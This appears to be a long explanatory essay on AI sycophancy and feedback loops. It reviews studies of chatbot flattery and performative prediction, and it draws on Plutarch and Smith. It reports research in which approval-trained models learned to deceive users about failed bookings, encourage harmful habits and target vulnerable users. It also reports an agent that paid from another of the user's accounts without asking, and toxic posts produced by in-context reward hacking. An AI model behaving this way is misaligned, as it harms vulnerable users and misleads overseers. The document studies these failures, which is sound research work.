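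The posts came from a search for words related to sycophancy, so they can't show how many users never notice it. Users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. Their approval would reward the model for agreeing even if they recognized the sycophancy.

Noticing sycophancy may be enough to limit the damage. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for a few minutes or decided straight away. Without a chat, people leaning in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart.

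An ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, with 62 per cent of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a fifth (0.22 standard deviations). Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82 per cent expected the gap to widen. When the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, 77 per cent of its arguments supported the user, and the narrowing almost disappeared. But even this version did not push people further apart than they were without AI.

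Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, much as the boss in Prendergast's model allows for a worker's wish to agree with her. Suppose a chatbot rates everyone's ideas 20 points too high. A user who knows this hears 80 and concludes that her idea is worth 60. If an update raises the exaggeration to 35 points without her knowledge, she hears 95 for the same idea and concludes that it is worth 75. The GPT-4o update was like this, because OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle and did not actively announce it.

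The study also found little sign that competition is making AI more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but this tendency has not increased significantly since 2024. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, but this difference was only marginally significant.

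This does not necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer sycophantic replies, because the two teams made different comparisons. Cheng's team compared sycophantic replies with replies that did not take the user's side, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one. People may like about as much agreement as current products give them but dislike any more than that. If so, training on approval would keep models sycophantic without making them steadily more so.

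The subjects of the conversations also differed. Someone describing a fight with their partner may want far more reassurance than someone deciding how to split three dollars with a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake. Meta's hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so a model trained on them would learn most from conversations in which users are most likely to want agreement.

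## An experiment that trained models on simulated users' approval

OpenAI and Meta combined users' reactions with other reward signals, so it is hard to tell what effect the reactions alone would have had. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models only on the approval of users played by other language models. The models lied to users and encouraged harmful habits. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded such replies, a model learned to give them to those users and to behave well with everyone else.

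### How the simulated users gave approval

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained Meta model with about 8 billion weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

| Setting | Situation | What won approval |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels an urge to drink, gamble, steal or do something similar | Support for the urge |
| Booking | The user wants a flight, hotel or table, but the booking tool always fails | Hiding the failure |
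| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Encouragement, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies higher |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Strong agreement |

The training ran in rounds.

1. The current model wrote one or two replies to each of many simulated users.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. This was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, except in the advice setting, where it was GPT-4o-mini.
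3. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. They discarded the rest.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimization adjusted the weights to make the approved replies more likely and the others less likely. Unlike the usual method, it does not need pairs of answers to the same question.
5. The updated model began the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

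### What the models learned

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because the model started out almost entirely harmless outside the advice setting, and the algorithm can only reinforce replies the model produces.

In a therapy conversation, the trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was "clever". In the booking setting, it claimed the booking had gone through, carried on as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the user should make the trip. It left out the risks when giving advice, and in political conversations it came to agree with even the most extreme views. Some of these habits also spread between settings. A model trained only on the advice setting lied about bookings too.

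Williams and colleagues found a similar increase in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights.

In these runs every user rewarded the harmful replies, so the experiment mainly shows that the original safety training was too weak to prevent the models from learning them. Assuming that every user would do this is fairly realistic for bookings, because no user can see that the tool has failed. It is least realistic for therapy talk, since many people would rate honest advice higher, so the researchers reran that setting with a mixture of users.

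### Targeting 2 per cent of users

Most users in the mixed runs preferred good advice, and a minority preferred encouragement. The model received notes about each user, and the notes on the minority implied that those users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others good advice.

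The researchers showed how precise this was by giving a model trained with a 10 per cent minority two versions of the same man, who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was tempted to use it to stay awake at work. The model told him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised his progress and challenged the idea that he needed the drug.

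An illustration with invented ratings shows why approval rewards this. Suppose that good advice earns a 7 from everyone, while encouragement earns a 9 from vulnerable users and a 2 from all others. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a model that encourages everybody averages 2.14, and a model that always gives good advice averages 7. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users averages

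0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 7.04

The average has risen by 0.04, so a developer who watched only this number would think the product had improved slightly, even though every vulnerable user is now getting harmful advice.

The training method can also give the vulnerable minority disproportionate influence. A thumbs-up goes to the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations, or about 62 in every 1,000. If the 20 vulnerable users of those 1,000 all received encouragement and gave it the highest ratings, they would supply about a third of the approved examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that malicious users can exploit a similar weakness, using a small amount of feedback to make a model spread false information.

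### How the model told users apart

The notes made the vulnerable users easy to recognize, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, this time with half the users vulnerable.

- Without the notes, the model learned to recognize vulnerable users from what they wrote. When their opening messages gave little away, it had difficulty in one-reply conversations but not in two-reply ones.
- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to encourage users who liked red, because the researchers had made those the vulnerable ones.
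- When the opening situations were identical, the model could learn who was vulnerable only from the user's next message. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

With the invented ratings above, encouragement raises the model's expected rating only if the chance that a user is vulnerable is more than 5 in 7, or about 71 per cent. If half of all users are vulnerable, a cue that is 2.5 times as common among them as among others reaches that threshold. If only 2 per cent are vulnerable, the cue has to be more than 120 times as common. The experiment shows that a model can target a tiny minority when its notes clearly identify them, and a large group when it has to infer who they are, but not that it can find a tiny minority from faint cues.

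Real users may give strong cues, however. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude.ai conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300, often because the user described several crises at length. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs received a thumbs-up more often than average, while those in which users had acted on the AI's advice or wording and showed signs of regret received one much less often than average. People who had not noticed the harm were therefore still rewarding it, although a vulnerable person does not necessarily give poor feedback.

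The experiment shows what a model could learn if dependence on a chatbot led users to reward harmful replies. It is not evidence that dependence has this effect on people, because the researchers decided in advance that dependent users would respond this way. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on raters in general.

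### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by continuing the model's safety training. In every round, they added examples from public datasets of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions: asking it whether a reply was harmful, giving it a set of principles, having it score harm on a five-point scale, and using the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

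In the booking setting, filtering made the deception subtler. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user would soon discover that a booking did not exist, but might never suspect that the weather was an excuse. The reviewer let many of these replies through, even though it could see that the tool had failed and had been instructed that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

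In therapy talk and politics, the reviewer removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar danger in training models to be truthful, which can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

A newer method, inoculation prompting, trains a model under an instruction that describes the unwanted behaviour, so that the behaviour is weaker when the instruction is removed. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used this method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it gives only partial protection when reinforcement learning rewards a model for gaming its task.

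### Why standard tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests measure whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and whether it rates a poem, argument or solution more favorably when the user says they like it. The toxicity test measures how offensively a model completes unfinished sentences.

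Training often left the test scores unchanged, even when all users had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2 per cent of users had done so, the scores were no different from the original model's. Continued safety training made some models look safer on the tests while they remained harmful in therapy conversations.

The tests contain nothing like the notes that triggered the harmful replies. A developer would do better to examine conversations like those used in training, but a small random sample could still miss the problem. If one user in 300 is vulnerable, 100 randomly chosen conversations have a 72 per cent chance of including no vulnerable users. The developer has to look for these users deliberately and separately judge the replies they receive.

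The model's written reasoning may not reveal the problem either. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that models trained in a similar way increasingly justified the behaviour that had earned them rewards.

### Simulated users, small models and a single reward

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They did not test the models on real users because repeatedly releasing them would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

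Later research gives reasons to doubt simulated ratings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and uniformly more positive in their feedback. Uniformly higher ratings would not have changed the 2024 result, because the training used only the highest and lowest ratings, but a difference in which replies simulated and real users preferred would matter. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that specially trained simulators matched people's ratings better than simulators that only followed instructions, like those in the 2024 experiment.

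The models were also small, and it is unclear whether larger ones would resist this training better or just get better at targeting people. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective. But when they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful than in short conversations.

The experiment's biggest difference from most commercial training is that approval was the only reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a broader reward, using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that distort a user's judgment or take over a personal decision. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not substantially increase or reduce such behaviour. A more balanced reward may therefore avoid teaching a model to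 exploit users, but it won't necessarily correct a model that already does so.

### Follow-up experiments in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments support parts of the 2024 result, but none of those described here repeats the test with a 2 per cent minority. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion weights to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misconduct such as disinformation rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, mostly by small amounts. The largest relative increase, 189 per cent, was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In the other model's posts, that share fell from 7.8 per cent to between 5.5 and 6.6 per cent, depending on the training method.

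El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), so its success with simulated customers partly carried over to people. But this model's rate of misrepresentation had risen only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, which could be chance, so the check is not good evidence that people reward deception.

Newer models can also take advantage of a vulnerable person without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers towards an option they would not otherwise have recommended. Twelve used a customer's distress or money trouble to push that option. Across the nine open models, the share of replies that exploited the customer's situation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned money trouble than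 when they said money was no problem. Distress raised the share by 6.7 points. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than knowledgeable ones. One of the newer models, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies.

This shows that many models can target people, but these models were instructed to, whereas those in the 2024 experiment learned to from training on simulated users' approval. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether such replies can be detected, which matters for filtering. Specially trained detectors separated exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones with 79 per cent accuracy, while general-purpose models used as judges averaged at most 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

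Changing when users give their ratings may work better than filtering. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on simulated customers' ratings. When customers rated the assistant immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, because the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In the other method, another model simulated what happened after the purchase, and customers rated the assistant only after seeing the outcome. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants.

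| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. A simulated outcome can be wrong, but the assistant cannot improve it by making false claims to the customer, so it works somewhat like an independent check. It is easier to simulate whether a television has the right resolution than what will happen to someone whose chatbot encouraged them to keep gambling. Liang and colleagues accept that more complex situations with long-term consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

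## Learning systems that change the data they learn from

In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users followed the same rules throughout training, regardless of how the model behaved. Real people may change what they do, believe or report after using a system for a while. If the developer then retrains the system on data from these users, the system learns partly from the effects of its own earlier answers. With repeated retraining, it can settle on a wrong answer that perfectly fits the data it collects.

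### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that judges a customer likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions drivers who follow a prediction of the fastest route and congest it.

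Most machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model in use. They write θ (theta) for the model's parameters, such as a language model's weights, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people are subject to that model. Z is one example from this distribution, such as a borrower's details and whether the borrower repaid. The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how badly the model does on that example. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

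PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the data used to score them. The "best" model can therefore mean two things. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data this one produces, so retraining doesn't change it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when every model is scored on the data it produces.

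Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and that each 10-point rise in the forecast adds 1 point to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 72.2 per cent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 75 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5 per cent of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

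### When repeated retraining settles

Developers usually respond to changing data with periodic retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of data moves by at most ε.
- γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.
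- β (beta) is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves each time. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0, as a navigation app might keep sending all its drivers to whichever road was empty last time.

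Under the theory, a model is good if it matches the data it receives. A bank's records of defaults are accurate even if its interest rates caused some of the defaults. But people's reports can be inaccurate, so a model can match them perfectly and still be wrong.

### How an answer of 10 becomes 15

Suppose that a system estimates a quantity whose true value is 10. Users report what they observe, but their reports move a fraction ε of the way towards the system's last answer. This is anchoring, which researchers have measured in raters who see a model's answer first. Users also add 0.5 to please the system. Their average report is

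report = (1 − ε) × 10 + ε × last answer + 0.5

After each round, the developer retrains the system to give the average report as its next answer. The process settles when the report and the answer are the same:

answer = 10 + 0.5 / (1 − ε)

The system settles at 11 if ε is 0.5 and at 15 if ε is 0.9. Users never add more than 0.5 in any round, but when ε is 0.9, anchoring carries nine-tenths of the previous round's error into the next. The table follows a system with an ε of 0.9 that starts with the right answer.

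| Rounds of retraining | Answer | Average report | Error measured against reports | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 10.50 | 10.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 12.05 | 12.34 | 0.30 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 13.26 | 13.43 | 0.17 | 3.26 |
| 20 | 14.39 | 14.45 | 0.06 | 4.39 |
| Eventually | 15.00 | 15.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

A developer who saw only the reports would think the system was improving. Its measured error falls to an average of zero while its true error grows to 5.

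With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition for convergence is that ε must be less than 1, which the system meets. The answer of 15 is also performatively optimal, because no other answer has a lower measured error. A developer who fully understood the system's influence on the reports, but still judged it by them, would therefore choose 15. If ε were 1, the answer would rise by 0.5 every round and never settle.

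The large error occurs only with both anchoring and flattery. If users add 0.5 but ignore the system's answer, the system settles at 10.5. If they are anchored but add nothing, the system eventually reaches 10, and anchoring only slows the correction. A system that starts at 15 would come within 0.5 of the truth after 4 rounds if ε is 0.5, and after 22 rounds if ε is 0.9.

Chance errors also last longer when influence is strong. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that uncertainty carries over from one round to the next. In the illustration, independent random errors in each round's average report would build up to about 1.2 times the size of a single round's error if ε is 0.5, and 2.3 times if it is 0.9.

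### Can retraining recover the truth?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about systems with a lot of influence. Hardt assumes that part of each outcome does not depend on the model. For example, people might watch a video partly because it is good and partly because the platform displays it prominently. The video's quality is then the "stable signal". Hardt proves that retraining can find this signal even when the model's influence is far stronger, provided the developer either penalizes large predictions or rescales the predictions to the same overall size after each round. If a click depends 90 per cent on where the platform displays an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality, retraining under either condition eventually ranks items by quality.

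Retraining recovers the ranking but not the absolute values. The ranking alone would often be enough for a video platform. But retraining also preserves flattery that does not depend on the system's last answer, because that flattery counts as part of the stable signal. Suppose two items have true values of 10 and 12, and ε is 0.9. If users add 0.5 to both, the system settles at 15 and 17, which is the right order. If they add 0.5 only to the first, perhaps because they think the developer favours it, the system settles at 15 and 12 and ranks the worse item first.

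Hardt also shows how to measure the system's influence from three successive versions. In the table, the first three answers would be 10, 10.5 and 10.95. The second change is nine-tenths of the first, so ε is 0.9. The part of the report that does not depend on the system is 10.5 − 0.9 × 10 = 1.5, and dividing this by 1 − ε, or 0.1, gives the final answer of 15 without further retraining. The developer cannot tell from these answers that 1 of the 1.5 comes from the truth and 0.5 from flattery. An independent measurement of the true value would reveal the split, and one would be enough if the flattery stayed constant.

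By the same reasoning, a fixed share of fresh human text can keep a language model from drifting when the rest of its training data comes from earlier models. If a tenth of the data in every round is fresh, the difference between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth each round, and the model eventually matches the human text.

This guarantee assumes that the human text does not depend on the model. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that models increasingly shape people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. Developers can filter out machine-written text or pay people to write new text, but neither measure can make the writers independent of the models they use. The long-run effects on human behaviour are unknown.

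### When people and a model count the same evidence twice

In the 10-to-15 illustration, anchoring without flattery is harmless in the long run because people always give some weight to what they observe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how this weight can disappear. In its model, a group of users and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each user makes new observations and tells the AI their current estimate and how certain they are of it. The AI combines these and reports the result to everyone. Users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it contains their views. They make the same mistake as a boss in Prendergast's model who hears a worker repeat her opinion and counts it as a second source.

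With N − 1 users, the group fails to find the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means accepting the other's stated certainty in full, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. A user's opinion reaches the AI with weight λ₁ and returns to each of the N − 1 users with weight λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1, repeated opinions gain weight faster than new observations do, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 users, this happens whenever λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed 0.1.

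Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group grows, so a product with millions of users may not pass the threshold as easily as its size suggests. Fact-checking and sources of knowledge that do not depend on users also work against lock-in. The condition is most useful as a warning that a group can end up with false beliefs even if nobody flatters anyone.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 agents, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on topics such as population decline and consulted an "authority" that only summarized their own views. Their opinions converged and they became more confident. Since the topics were matters of opinion, this shows that the agents' views became less diverse, but not that they converged on something false. The researchers had also told the agents how much to trust the authority.

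The team looked for field evidence in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In some cases, though, variety increased over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models. A new version may also attract different users or tasks, so a drop in variety is weak evidence that people's beliefs have narrowed, and no evidence that people tailored their messages to please the models.

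### Measuring a system's influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a firm's system can change the people who use it:

P = the largest possible average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)) over all users

In this formula, z(u) is the current data on user u, such as the time they spend watching a kind of video. If the firm took action f, the data would become z_f(u), and "dist" is the distance between the two. The firm's performative power, P, is the average change across users under whichever available action changes them most. If the system in the 10-to-15 illustration can alter its answer by up to 2 points, its power over users' reports is 1 point when ε is 0.5 and 1.8 points when ε is 0.9.

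A firm with performative power can improve its predictions by learning more about people as they are or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that the most a firm can gain from steering is proportional to P, so a firm with little power may as well just learn from the data it has.

They then model people who change their own details to get a favourable decision, such as video makers who adapt their work to a recommendation system. The firm's power over them depends on how much better its service is than the alternatives. If a favourable decision is worth 10 to someone and the best alternative is worth 7, they will put in effort worth up to 3 to get it. If the alternative is worth 9, they will put in at most 1. This advantage resembles the dependence of people who give feedback, since both concern what a person stands to lose. A monopoly has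 more power if it can tailor decisions to each person. Competition reduces that power, and in a simple version of the model, two firms with interchangeable services have none.

Performative power measures any change, including harmless change. A navigation app may have great power over which roads people take and still receive accurate travel times. To predict whether feedback will get worse, a developer would have to measure the system's power over what people report separately from its power over what they do.

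Outsiders can estimate some kinds of performative power without a firm's help. Hardt and colleagues suggest using studies of how an item's position on a page affects whether people click on it, which give a lower bound on the firm's power. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2026) took a more direct approach in a field experiment, using a browser extension to alter people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds and randomly assigning participants to different ranking methods or a control group. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension in the summer of 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. A similar extension could vary an AI system's answers and record how people's ratings or reports changed, though it would leave out everyone who quickly uninstalled it.

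A system's influence on its users also makes it harder to learn about people who do not yet use it. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Performative Learning Theory* that a model faces a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, existing users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. A developer who tested the model only on existing users would then be badly misled.

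### Training methods that reward a system for changing its data

Nothing in the 10-to-15 illustration selects a system for its effect on people's reports. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods do select for such effects. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's incoming data caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to drive readers away "hidden" if the system does not learn to act on it.

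They built two simple tasks, which they call unit tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is normally zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner that uses this trick fails the test.

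Plain training almost always passed. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and predicting more than 0.5 increases that error. The benefit comes a round later, and the algorithm does not connect it with the earlier prediction.

Population-based training often failed. This method trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 ends up with a lower error, so the method copies it. Failures were more common with large populations, which are more likely to contain such a learner, and with short intervals, which make selection more frequent. The measure of success was the same as in plain training, and only the way of choosing between learners was different.

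The other unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round earns 1 more, so an agent that always cooperates does better over time. The researchers set the agents to maximize only their immediate reward, so an agent passes if it defects. Agents again passed under plain training but often failed under population-based training.

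Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs. The agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, which makes cooperation look better than it is. These failures occurred only when the researchers gave the agent a particular starting state and a made-up memory, and otherwise it always learned to defect.

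Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that makes the next round easier then helps whichever learner arrives next, and gains no advantage over its rivals. In the unit tests, swapping reduced failures almost to the level of plain training, although a population of ten learners with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With Q-learning, it prevented every failure.

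Context swapping did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, where readers became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top and used the service more when they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests further and faster, typically until only one type of reader remained. Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and it made learning worse when the researchers used plain training. They think this is because the copies of the environment become less alike, so what works in one no longer works in another.

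The simulation is crude, and Krueger and colleagues built the shift in readers' interests into it. Still, the unit tests show a risk that does not depend on the simulation's details. A developer who tries several versions of a product for a month and keeps the one with the best ratings is also selecting on results over time. If one version earns better ratings by making its users easier to please, this procedure will favour it, even if the method that trained each version would never have learned to change users in this way.

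### Drift in a model with fixed weights

The loop can persist even when a model's weights are fixed, because the model can read the results of its earlier actions. Pan's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), calls one result in-context reward hacking. A model given a goal acts, sees the response and tries again. By the end it scores higher on the goal but also does more harm. Unlike ordinary reward hacking, which arises during training, this happens while people are using the model.

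In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote posts for Twitter (now X) about 100 news stories. After each round, another model judged whether the new post was more engaging than the previous one, and the winner went into GPT-4's next prompt. The posts became both more engaging and more toxic. In an early post about a deadly crowd crush in Seoul, GPT-4 gave the number of dead and asked for prayers. After 11 rounds, it was blaming "FAULTY leadership" and warning readers that their city could be next. Telling it to avoid toxicity reduced the effect but did not remove it. When Pan repeated the experiment with three models from the Claude 3 family, the effect was worse in larger models.

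In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did simulated office and banking tasks in which some of the tools returned errors. The models completed more tasks by working around the errors, but they also broke more serious rules. In one case, GPT-3.5 had to send $332, but the account held too little money. It tried to add $1,000, which failed, and then paid from another of the user's accounts without asking.

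Language models played the audience and the bank in these experiments, and the models tested are now old, so the results don't show how often current models behave this way. The feedback also wasn't flattery, since an error message about a low balance was accurate and the posts probably were more engaging. The harm came from pursuing a goal that left out things people care about.

Distorted feedback could cause the same kind of drift. The formula behind the 10-to-15 illustration does not depend on a model's weights, so a model that reads the latest reports and answers with their average would also go from 10 to 15. Starting a new conversation would stop the drift, unless the system had saved the reports or its own answers to memory.

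Pan recommends testing models over many rounds of feedback, because the rise in toxicity became statistically detectable only after several rounds. Pan also recommends simulating different kinds of loop. When four GPT-4 agents competed and each saw only the most engaging post from the previous round, toxicity still rose, so preventing a model from rereading its own posts would not have solved the problem. According to Pan, similar loops have since led to misbehaviour in two commercial products, xAI's chatbot Grok and OpenAI's programming agent Codex.

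## Whether flattery works through false information, reward or self-image

Flattery can harm a person by giving them false information, by rewarding the wrong behaviour, or by raising their opinion of themselves. A learning system can also go wrong in the first two ways, through its data or its training. How a person reacts when they later receive accurate information should depend on which of the three caused the harm.

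- False information: flattery gives the hearer wrong beliefs about the world, such as how strong an army is. The hearer should correct them quickly after a trustworthy report.
- Reward: praise is pleasant, so the hearer repeats whatever earned it. Accurate information changes little, because the hearer may know the facts already. The behaviour should last until the rewards change.
- Self-image: praise raises the hearer's view of their own ability, so they give less weight to later criticism. They should dismiss accurate information that contradicts them.

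Suppose a ruler believes the army has 130 working tanks, while honest inspectors count 100. If the ruler treats an inspector's count as four times as reliable as their own estimate, one report brings the estimate down to 106. If praise has convinced the ruler that their own judgment is four times as reliable as an inspector's, one report brings it down only to 124, and it takes 16 reports to reach 106. A ruler who wants applause may accept the count of 100 at once but keep boasting of 130.

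Flattery that works through reward can look the same from outside as flattery that works through self-image, because in both cases the person carries on after bad news. But someone who carries on for the applause still believes the true figure and would bet on it in private, whereas an inflated self-image would lead them to bet on the wrong one.

### Plutarch and Adam Smith on praise

Around AD 100, the Greek writer Plutarch wrote an essay for Philopappus, a descendant of kings, on how to tell a flatterer from a friend. He argues that self-love makes everyone their own greatest flatterer, so an outside flatterer only has to confirm what a person already wants to believe.

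Plutarch thinks simple false beliefs do little harm. He writes that an ugly man who is told he is handsome "is not for long a party to the deception" (translation published by the Perseus digital library). Although this belief is about himself, he can correct it by looking in a mirror. An inflated self-image is harder to correct when it also changes how the person judges the evidence.

Plutarch is more worried about praise that teaches people to enjoy their vices. Flatterers called the cruelty of Sicily's tyrants "hatred of wickedness" and compared kings to Apollo for humming a tune, which delighted the kings so much that they went on to disgrace themselves. Their delight is a reward, but the praise also changed their idea of what was good. Plutarch adds that people who have made a mistake tend to see a critic as an enemy, as we would expect if flattery works through self-image.

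People can flatter through actions as well as words. King Mithridates thought of himself as a physician, and some of his companions let him operate on them. He took their trust as proof of his skill.

Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, separates the desire for praise from the desire to deserve it. He argues that other people's praise strengthens our belief that we deserve it, so a wise person takes little pleasure in praise they know is unearned. But a foolish liar enjoys applause for adventures he knows he never had. The applause rewards him without giving him any false belief, so telling him the facts would change nothing.

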